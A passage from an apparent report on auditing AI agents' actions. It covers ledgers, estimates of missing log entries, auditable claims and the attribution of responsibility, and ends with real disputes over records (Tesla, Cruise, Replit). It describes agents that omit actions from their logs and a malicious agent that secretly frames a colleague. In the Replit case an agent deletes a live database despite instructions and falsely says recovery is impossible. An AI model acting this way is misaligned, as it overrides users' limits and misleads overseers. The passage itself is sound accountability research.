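In Zhao's example, the firm's own staff run the mail gateway and the authorisation server, but they work in different teams from the one that runs the agent. This separation is enough to catch a faulty agent, or a team that hides its mistakes from the rest of the firm. A customer in a dispute with the firm has less reason to trust the records, since the firm controls all of them.

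Dai and colleagues faced the same objection, since whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. They therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the fourth test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, although those also matched. They retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, so an operator who expects to need copies months later should ask the provider how long it keeps them.

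The provider's copy is weaker evidence if the provider is also the operator. An AI company that runs an agent on its own model holds both the log and the provider's copy, so the independent record has to come from the bank, the recipient's mail server or the customer. Attested hardware could show outsiders which program wrote the company's ledger, but it wouldn't help with actions that never reached that program.

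### Estimating how many actions are missing

Sometimes every available record has gaps. Suppose the shop's agent also edits customers' addresses. The software reports its activity to a monitoring service but loses some reports when the connection fails. A nightly copy of the database shows the final addresses, but not edits that the agent later overwrote. If a trusted counter numbered every edit, the missing numbers would reveal most of the losses. When there is no such counter, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies a method that ecologists use to count animals.

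Say 60 edits appear in both records, 20 appear only in the activity reports and 15 only in the nightly copy. The reports therefore include 60 of the 75 edits in the nightly copy, or 80%. If they include 80% of all edits, the 80 edits they contain imply a total of 100. The two records together show 95, so about 5 edits are in neither. The general formula is

missing from both = (only in the first × only in the second) / in both.

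Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions and shutting down the programs that forwarded two activity logs. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were in no record. The method gives a range as well as a single estimate, and the range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many of them apparently caused by a laptop that had gone to sleep or was low on battery. If those runs count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300, which isn't enough to establish the 90% success rate Theodoro had set as the standard.

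The improvement came from the record of the final state. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs. The same outage had interrupted both logs, so their agreement was little evidence about what both had missed. Two logs sent over one network connection can miss the same events, so the second adds little independent evidence.

The method can also fail without any sign of it in the estimate. It needs exact identifiers, an itemised record of every route, and a final-state record that shows lost actions about as often as other actions. In simulations on complete logs, Theodoro made losses a fifth more likely for actions that the final state couldn't show, and the success rate fell to about 19%. When the agent used a batch tool that appeared in the logs as a single call, the rate was 76%. Theodoro therefore concludes that an auditor has to check these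 conditions in the system's design.

Even a good estimate gives only a number. The shop could learn from it that about five address changes are missing, which is a reason to search further, but it wouldn't learn which customers they affected.

### The privacy cost

A second record creates another copy of customers' information. Dai and colleagues' ledger stored every request to the model and every reply, which in the shop would include complaints, addresses and anything else customers typed. The ledger needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because some harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the software kept each version.

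*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that operators log selectively and control who can read the logs. Zhao says more specifically that the second record should keep only the fields needed to test the claim in question, with limits on access and retention. To reconcile refunds, the shop needs the reference, amount, date, status and some way to identify the receiving account, but not the customer's complaint.

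Cutting too much makes the record useless, however. Nian and colleagues distinguish between an action that appears in a log and one that an auditor can reconstruct from it. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* describes a ledger that left out the arguments of rejected tool calls, to keep text written by the model out of the audit record. For ten days of measurements, the researchers could tell that a required field was missing but not where the model had put the value instead. They eventually added a temporary record of the arguments.

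Figuera's receipts contain only hashes of a call's input and output, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether the amount was off by one cent or $1,620. The receipts also leave some details unencrypted in the public log, including which service signed each receipt, so an outsider could learn that an agent keeps calling a particular clinic or bank. For refunds, the shop would do better to keep the amounts readable, restrict access to them, and leave the rest of the conversation out of the second record.

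## Reaching a verdict on a disputed action

After reconciliation, the bookkeeper has a list of mismatches, but someone still has to decide what they prove. Suppose the shop has promised that a manager approves every large refund, and a customer disputes this. Two auditors could read the same records and disagree because one treats $500 as large and the other $1,000, or because only one accepts a click in the shop's own software as approval. In Zhao's procedure, the auditor decides what counts as "large" and as "approval" before reading any records.

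### Fixing the claim in advance

The auditor and the operator first agree on four things:

1. the policy, including its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can obtain them;
4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

A claim that specifies all four is "auditable". Zhao adapted the idea from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, under which an accountant checks before taking a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it names no policy, period or record.

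The version matters for refund R-4471 because $1,800 was above the agent's old limit but within the new one the shop set that afternoon. Agreeing on the terms early also stops the shop from redefining "large" after it sees which refunds lack an approval.

Zhao describes a hypothetical firm whose agent reads documents, summarises them and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". An auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The auditor will use the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

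The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and one grant may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. The firm could pass the audit even if its original statement was false, so it should publish the narrower claim instead.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The decision rule allows three verdicts. A claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied with the policy. It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. In every other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

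Nian and colleagues use the same three outcomes for single actions. They prove that one missing field can make a policy impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if the shop's policy allows refunds only to the account that paid, and no entry identifies the receiving account, no one can tell from the log whether a refund followed the policy.

A 2011 paper on auditing, *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, also allows for gaps by treating each fact in a log as true, false or unknown. An unknown result does not count as a pass, and *Operational Identity* (2026) warns that reporting the two together would let a system that nobody could examine appear compliant. For example, "no violations found in 400 emails" is misleading if the auditor could check only 250 of them.

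### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao gives the auditor different evidence in five situations. The first concerns the whole claim, and the other four each concern a single email.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's configuration, with no record of what it sent | March claim undecidable |
| The agent's log, the server's log and the gateway's log agree on one email | This email complied |
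| The agent's log contains a user's confirmation, but the complete server log contains no grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| No surviving record shows a grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's log passes verification but lacks an email that the gateway recorded | Undecidable for this email |

The configuration includes an approval step, but it also lets the agent write to any address. It shows only what the agent was able to do in March.

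In the second situation, the server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. Four seconds later, the gateway recorded a delivery to that recipient with the same attachment hash. This email complied, but to support the claim, the auditor would also have to match every other delivery in March to a grant.

The third email went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat interface had logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but the authorisation server had issued no grant. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The missing grant doesn't show that Alvarez objected to sending the email or was wrong to confirm it.

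Neither of the gaps described earlier, the lost log and the extra email, shows a breach, because a grant may have existed and a person may have sent the email. The lost log is still a record-keeping failure, and Zhao would have the auditor report it separately from the verdict.

### When a missing entry proves something

No surviving record shows a grant for the press email or for the email from the lost hour, but only the press email counts as a breach. The server's log covers the whole period in which anyone could have approved a grant for the press email, so the missing entry means there was no grant. The firm may have lost the record of a grant for the other email.

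The verdict therefore depends heavily on knowing that the server's log is complete, which the constructed case assumes. A real auditor would need evidence of this, such as grant numbers with no gaps and an outside copy of the latest number. Nian and colleagues describe the same difficulty with approvals and retries. They suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly, but treat this as an open problem.

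### Tying an approval to its arguments

The verdict ignores Alvarez's click because the agent's own interface recorded it, which means the party under audit supplied the evidence of its own permission. The June text of the draft that became AIMS (IETF, 2026) forbids an agent to treat a confirmation on its own screen as sufficient authorisation, and requires the agent to connect the confirmation to a grant from the authorisation server.

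The approval also has to include the action's arguments, as with the shop's log entries. If it included only the name of the refund tool, it would cover a $1,800 refund as well as a $180 one.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling what agents may do, has an option that checks each call against a permit before the call goes out. Each permit names the operation and its exact arguments. The software rejects any call that doesn't match an unused permit, and each permit works only once, even if the tool then fails. The single-use rule suits payments, because a call that appears to have failed may have moved the money, and retrying without a new permit could pay it twice.

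People who approve hundreds of individual calls may stop reading them. Zhao therefore also accepts a grant for a defined batch of calls, which an auditor can still check. Neither kind of grant shows what the person understood when giving it.

### Why identical records force the verdict

The proofs in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assume that some parties can be trusted more than others. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never logs an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, are outside the audited party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. The proofs also assume that when an independent writer records an approval for a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder.

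A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose the agent's log is the only record, and it lists two emails, both with valid grants. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The log is identical in both histories.
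2. The rule works from the log alone, so it returns the same verdict for both.
3. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, because the third email broke the policy.
4. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first, because both emails complied.
5. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

This argument applies to emails and to any other case where two possible histories leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them.

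It also explains why a claim is easier to contradict than to support. For the press email, the gateway recorded the delivery, the agent's log identifies the agent as the sender, and the complete server log contains no grant. Every history that fits these records includes an email sent without a grant, so the claim is false whatever the other records contain or omit.

To support the claim that the agent sent no unapproved emails, the auditor has to rule out every history with a hidden breach. Suppose the agent could have sent an extra unapproved email, left it out of its log, and changed no independent record. Then for every history in which the claim is true, there is another with the same records in which it is false, so a sound rule can never return "supported". If the agent sent 400 emails in March, one proven breach refutes the claim, but matching 399 of the emails isn't enough to support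 it.

Signatures, hash chains and anchors make no difference here, because the hidden email isn't among the entries they protect. Likewise, if the independent record of an approval omits the amount, the records are the same whether the manager approved $180 or $1,800.

These results give conditions that are necessary for support but not sufficient. The auditor would also need reason to believe, for example, that no email could bypass the gateway.

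### If the assumptions fail

The assumption that an audited party never invents actions is doubtful. Dai and colleagues made a harness invent actions, and a careless harness can log a refund that the payment company declined. The proof about identical records still holds without the assumption, because dropping it only adds possible histories. But the case that the agent sent the press email becomes weaker. If several people share the agent's mail account, the gateway shows only that the account sent the email. The evidence that the agent sent it is an entry in the agent's own log, which a team trying to protect a colleague could have written.

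The bigger weakness may be the assumption that independent writers are accurate, because a rule that treats one exception as decisive needs very accurate records. Suppose the authorisation server fails to log one grant in a thousand, and the agent sends 200 emails a month, all properly approved. There is about an 18% chance that at least one email will appear to lack a grant and wrongly contradict the month's claim. With 2,000 emails, the chance is about 86%.

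If any record could be wrong, a claim would nearly always be true in one possible history and false in another, so a sound rule would return "undecidable" almost every time. Auditors must therefore accept some risk of error, but the three verdicts give them no way to state it. It seems sensible to look for another trace of the missing item before declaring a claim contradicted. In the constructed case, each grant is a signed token, so a saved copy could prove that a grant existed even if the server had failed to log it.

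Nobody has yet tried the method on a real dispute. Zhao made up the records for the email case and ran no agent. The proposed test would start with complete records containing known violations, then delete fields or whole records and re-sign a shortened log. Researchers would count correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false contradictions, and time each check. Even a good result would apply only to policies that can be checked from a log, which excludes "The email discloses no identifying information" because someone has to judge what the text reveals.

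### From a broken policy to a responsible party

The verdict on the press email doesn't determine who is responsible for it. Alvarez clicked "confirm", a programmer let that click release the email, and the firm's IT staff didn't make the gateway check for a grant. If any one of them had acted differently, the email might not have gone out. Zhao leaves responsibility to a separate judgement. Two other proposals from 2026 are attempts to calculate it.

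Both start from asking what would have happened otherwise. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this question into a number. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. In an election won 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Anyone who wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

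### Causal grades in Audita

Du and Chen built Audita, the audit system based on signed messages, to apply this idea to groups of agents and robots. Each message cites the earlier messages that its sender acted on and states the effect that the sender intends. After an accident, the system works like this:

1. The investigator defines the harm as a condition, such as a robot coming closer to a worker than the safety limit allows.
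2. The software discards every command whose effect never reached the harm.
3. It grades the remaining causes by a version of the formula above.
4. It reruns the events without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.
5. It compares each party's conduct with a list of duties registered for that party.

The report then covers the four elements of negligence: whether a party had a duty, whether the party breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. The $1,800 refund required both the agent's mistake and the manager's decision to raise the limit, because the old limit would have blocked the payment. Each therefore gets a grade of 1, since the grades don't have to add up to 1. If either of two commands would have caused an accident on its own, each would get 1/2.

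If the agent had a duty to refund the amount in the order record, it breached that duty. A manager who was entitled to raise the limit contributed to the loss but breached no duty, so Audita would report the manager as involved but not culpable. The agent can't repay $1,620, so someone has to decide whether the shop or a supplier is responsible for the loss.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems with planted faults. In 138 of the 145 incidents, both a solver and the aggregator (the model that combined the solvers' answers) were causes, so naming one culprit would have left out the other. The researchers measured each method's error by how far its grades were from the correct ones. A language model asked to name the culprit had an error of 0.589, while Audita had an error of 0.159 without access to the right answers. The best alternative, which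 divides credit by a formula from game theory, had an error of 0.223, but it did better than Audita when the team used the smallest of the three models tested.

They also simulated robot accidents, using structures from 42 public accident records. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita never assigned blame, while the language model always did, even though its prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. That model, Qwen2.5-72B, is well behind the current best, and a newer one might do better.

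The "correct" grades in these results came from the same theory of causation that Audita uses, together with the duties the researchers had registered. A low error therefore shows that the software applies the theory well, but it doesn't show that a judge would agree with the theory. When the researchers changed only the registered duties and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

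The method also needs events that someone can rerun. On 184 recorded failures that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly worse than the language model, which scored between 41.3% and 51.1% depending on the prompt format. A company that rents its model from a provider probably couldn't repeat a run exactly and would have to compare the results of many reruns. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination to messages outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but didn't shift any onto the wrong party.

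### Making an innocent party a cause

One of Du and Chen's own attacks shows why a causal grade shouldn't decide blame. A malicious agent secretly follows a rule to issue a harmful command if a colleague's routine message arrives, and to cite that message when it does. Otherwise it behaves normally. The colleague sends the message, as its job requires, and the harm follows. The harm would not have happened without the message, so the innocent colleague is a genuine cause, with a grade of 1. Every signature in the record is also valid.

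The researchers ran this attack and a related one in 600 simulated incidents. The victim's causal grade reached 1 in all of them, but Audita never found the victim culpable, because it finds a party culpable only if that party's own recorded conduct breached a duty. It also identified the attacker each time. However, this protection depends on the list of duties. If the list had required the victim to check what others would do with its message, the same conduct might have counted as a breach.

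An agent can follow all its registered duties and still make an honest mistake that causes harm. Du and Chen prove that no test based only on the record can both clear every party that followed its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want something closer to percentages. By provenance they mean a record that links an outcome to the components and people behind it. They define a party's causal contribution as

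κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's decisions had been removed or neutralised).

The contribution counts only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, given what a well-informed person in that role should have known. A company therefore can't escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. The shares add up to 1, with each party's share proportional to its contribution and any remainder going to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or compensation schemes.

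For the refund, removing either the agent's mistake or the higher limit would have prevented the loss, so κ is 1 for both the model's supplier and the manager. If both could have foreseen it and there is no remainder, each gets half. If only the manager could have foreseen it, the supplier's share is zero, but the manager's could be 100% or 10%, with the rest going to institutions. The definition doesn't determine which, because it sets the remainder to 1 minus the shares and has no separate rule for the size of the shares.

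The formula also works poorly when either of two commands would have caused the harm on its own. Removing just one wouldn't prevent the harm, so κ is zero for both parties and the institutions are assigned all the responsibility. Audita assigns half to each party in that case, which seems closer to what most people would say.

Hu and colleagues would further divide responsibility by dimensions such as law and professional standards, with weights that people set for each deployment. They accept that people will disagree about the weights, and argue that it is better to disagree openly. That is a reasonable defence, but a 37% share of responsibility would still depend partly on measurement and partly on a policy choice about the weights.

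No experiment has yet measured such shares. The researchers trained monitors on logs from four agent benchmarks to predict, partway through a run, whether it was about to fail, and the monitors did much better than chance. In a web-browsing benchmark, one pattern, a badly aimed search query, carried an estimated failure risk of 0.51. The paper attributes that pattern to the developer of the agent's search skill for not limiting what it retrieves, but this is the researchers' interpretation, not a result of the formula. A monitor can predict that a run will fail without showing whose decision caused the failure. Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor that nobody can observe directly.

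### Causal contribution is not blame

Chockler and Halpern distinguished responsibility from blame when they proposed their formula. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 because blame depends on what each believed before firing. Similarly, a doctor whose treatment kills a patient may be fully responsible in the causal sense but not to blame, if the doctor neither knew nor should have known about the side effect. Their measure of blame leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, which they say moral judgements seem to need.

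*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that responsibility may depend on what each agent was able to do. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. So even a correct measure of blame wouldn't determine who should pay.

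Paying for a mistake can also be simpler than dividing the blame for it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that corporate law assigns liability to a firm as a single entity, not to its individual employees, and suggests something similar for groups of agents. The shop can correct a payment without first telling the customer's bank whether the model or the refund limit was at fault. Working out who or what was at fault is more useful afterwards, when the shop wants to recover money from a supplier or prevent the next mistake. Du and Chen likewise offer their verdict as an input to human and legal judgement, not as a division of liability.

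### Who should bear the doubt

Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information, and whether missing information should ever count as a violation, but leaves both questions open. The answers affect how carefully operators keep their logs. Suppose an unapproved refund costs the shop a $1,000 penalty and a lost log costs it $100. A manager who knows that the log shows an unapproved refund can save the shop $900 by losing the log.

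Treating every gap as a violation would remove that incentive, but it would punish a shop for a genuine disk failure as if the shop had cheated. It would also invite false complaints, because anyone who learned that the shop had lost an afternoon's log could claim that the agent had promised them money that afternoon.

A fairer approach is probably to keep the factual verdict at "undecidable" and decide separately who bears the loss. The loss should usually fall on whoever controlled the missing record and could reasonably have kept it. What counts as reasonable depends on the system. Devillier's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists factors in whether a producer should build in logging: the size and type of risk, other ways of getting the information, technical feasibility, and cost. The risk from an agent that can pay out $2,000 without approval easily justifies backing up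 its log. Some legal proposals go further and presume certain facts against a party that failed to keep or disclose its logs.

Doubt that counts against the organisation shouldn't automatically count against its employees. The firm lost the server's log, which Alvarez didn't control. It may be fair to make the firm bear the consequences of being unable to prove an approval, but it would be unfair to discipline Alvarez because the log is missing.

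Audita reports a range when evidence is missing. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause an accident, and someone deletes one of them from the record. The grade for the sender of the surviving command changes from 1/2 to a range from 1/2 to 1, because the remaining evidence no longer rules out that this command was the only cause. Anyone who wants to give the accused the benefit of the doubt can use the lower figure, which the deletion can't raise.

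The report also names the author of each missing message, but the author may not be the person who deleted it. Someone who wanted to make Alvarez look guilty could delete Alvarez's approval, so an investigator should find out who had access to the record before drawing conclusions from the name.

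## Five disputes over what a computer record showed

The shop's bookkeeper could open the log, but in real disputes people may argue for years over whether a record exists before anyone can read it. This happened after a fatal crash in Florida in 2019.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped a phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car went through a flashing red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph, then hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

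Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, alleging that a defect in Autopilot had caused the crash. They wanted the car's "snapshot" to find out what it had detected. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how snapshots work. The car's computer compiles its data into a package, compresses it and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's software unpacks the files, indexes them and distributes them across its servers. Tesla can then use them to make a video of what the car was detecting and planning.

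Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. Tesla, which would later be the defendant, then had the only copy that was easy to read.

When the plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, Tesla searched its servers by the car's Autopilot computer identifier and by the trip identifier. It found camera video and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court that it had handed over everything it had. Tesla now accepts that the snapshot was on its servers all along, but maintains that it made those statements sincerely after a reasonable search.

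The police had the other copy without knowing it. About two months after the crash, David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. Riso testified that a technician there said the downloaded data was corrupted. The technician testified that the Autopilot computer had never been powered on, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching the computer on could start a software update, which might overwrite files already marked for deletion.

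Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) quotes the investigator's testimony that a Tesla lawyer offered to dictate the police's written request for data. Tesla's reply included call logs and an owner's manual but not the snapshot. Techdirt agrees with the plaintiffs that the lawyer worded the request to exclude the snapshot.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the highway patrol. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot computer, but the hacker objected strongly and worked instead from a forensic copy, which reproduces everything in the computer's storage, including deleted files. Within minutes the hacker found the crash data and Tesla's confirmation of receipt. The confirmation was as important as the data because it showed that Tesla had received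 the snapshot within moments of the crash.

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had deliberately hidden the snapshot and tried to destroy it, and they asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish the company by entering judgment against it without a trial. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the central copy. Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld or tried to destroy evidence on purpose. In an April 2025 order, she called the failure negligent and made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. Joel Smith, a lawyer for Tesla, said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

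At the trial, both sides relied on the recovered data. In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 mph (about 91 feet a second), those detections would have come about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Smith told the jury that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The snapshot could show what the car had detected, but not how a reasonably safe car should have responded.

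In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Tesla called the verdict "wrong" and said the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day, according to Michigan Public (2025). It also said a pre-trial agreement would greatly reduce what it had to pay.

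Tesla (2025) argued in a motion for a new trial that the dispute over the data had unfairly influenced the jury. Three witnesses had testified only about that dispute. Bloom had ruled that the evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but had let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. The expert could only guess at the jury's reasons. But if Tesla is right about the effect, its failure to find a record that it considered helpful to its defence hurt it badly.

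Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. The brief addresses only product liability and the size of the punitive award, and neither issue depends on how Tesla handled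 the snapshot.

People sometimes confuse Bloom's order with a harsher one issued later that year in a different lawsuit. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a Florida state judge penalised Tesla in that lawsuit for repeatedly failing to produce documents about vehicle testing.

### The driver and the car's data in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, where drivers have to turn right. It went straight on and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been engaged. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that Avila's family sued both Tesla and the driver within a week, and that their petition repeats the driver's claim. The driver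 also told police about passing out at the wheel, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

Tesla gave its version within days. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, had reached 73 mph, and had kept the pedal pressed after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

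The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, released preliminary findings on 15 July. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) says the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more advanced Tesla system than Autopilot. Data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had then overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

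The driver was therefore right that a driving system was engaged, but wrong if the claim was that the system controlled the car's speed. A log that recorded only whether the system was on would have supported the driver's account. This log showed the override because it recorded the pedal position separately. Similarly, separate fields for request and execution would show where the shop's refund went wrong.

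Fortune (2026) reported the finding as a sign that the software was not to blame. The NTSB has not drawn that conclusion and is still determining the probable cause. Pedal data can't show why somebody pressed the pedal. A driver might press it on purpose, mistake it for the brake, or press it while losing consciousness, and would be far more to blame in some of these cases than in others. The sheriff's office said the driver was not drunk and was cooperating. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published its findings. The charge remains an allegation unless a court convicts.

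Covering Katy, a local news site, wrote that the NTSB had independently corroborated Tesla's account. The NTSB is independent of Tesla, but its finding about the pedal came from data that the car had recorded. If a faulty sensor had wrongly registered a pressed pedal, Tesla and the NTSB could both have repeated the mistake. There is no sign that this happened, and the sheriff's office found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction. Security camera footage confirmed the car's path, and such footage can help check a car's speed, but a camera outside the car can't show what the driver's foot was doing.

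Tesla publicly described the Katy data within four days, but the Key Largo plaintiffs didn't have the snapshot until five and a half years after the crash. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and Bloom found negligence in Key Largo, not concealment. Still, in both cases Tesla had access to the data before the people suing it did, so it had the first chance to tell the public what the data showed. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that recovering the data after a similar crash today would be impossible.

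### What Cruise told regulators in San Francisco

In the Cruise case, the company had a full recording of the crash, and the dispute was over what it had told regulators. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

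Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved again. Exponent concluded that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software's record was therefore wrong, even though the car's cameras had filmed the collision.

Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day, when many people at the company already knew about the dragging. The DMV later said the video it had seen ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise had not mentioned the second movement. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the complete video on 3 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

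The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had relied on playing the full video in their meetings to show officials the dragging. A poor internet connection had probably stopped some officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise accepted these conclusions. Because Cruise chose the investigators, their finding on intent deserves less weight than a court's would.

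Cruise's written reports were harder to excuse because a bad connection could not explain their omissions. Its early reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, omitted the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case as long as Cruise kept to the terms.

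The human driver had started the chain of events, and public discussion at first focused largely on that driver. The full video made Cruise answerable for the car's second movement and for failing to disclose it. A hash of the video would have proved that nobody had edited the file, but the DMV could not have learned from the hash that the clip its officials remembered had ended too soon. The DMV needed its own copy of the video and a written account of every movement the car had made.

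### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

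The agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, the reverse of the false successes that Advani measured. This could have done great harm if Lemkin had believed it and started again from nothing. A user told that recovery is impossible should check the platform's list of backups before believing the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This response placed responsibility on the company for giving the agent access to live data, as well as on the agent for disobeying an instruction.

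The evidence is much weaker than in the Tesla and Cruise cases. The public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots and Masad's replies, not from evidence tested in court. News reports widely repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". This is another of the agent's statements about itself, written when Lemkin asked for an explanation, so it is poor evidence of why the agent deleted anything.

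### Horizon and the subpostmasters

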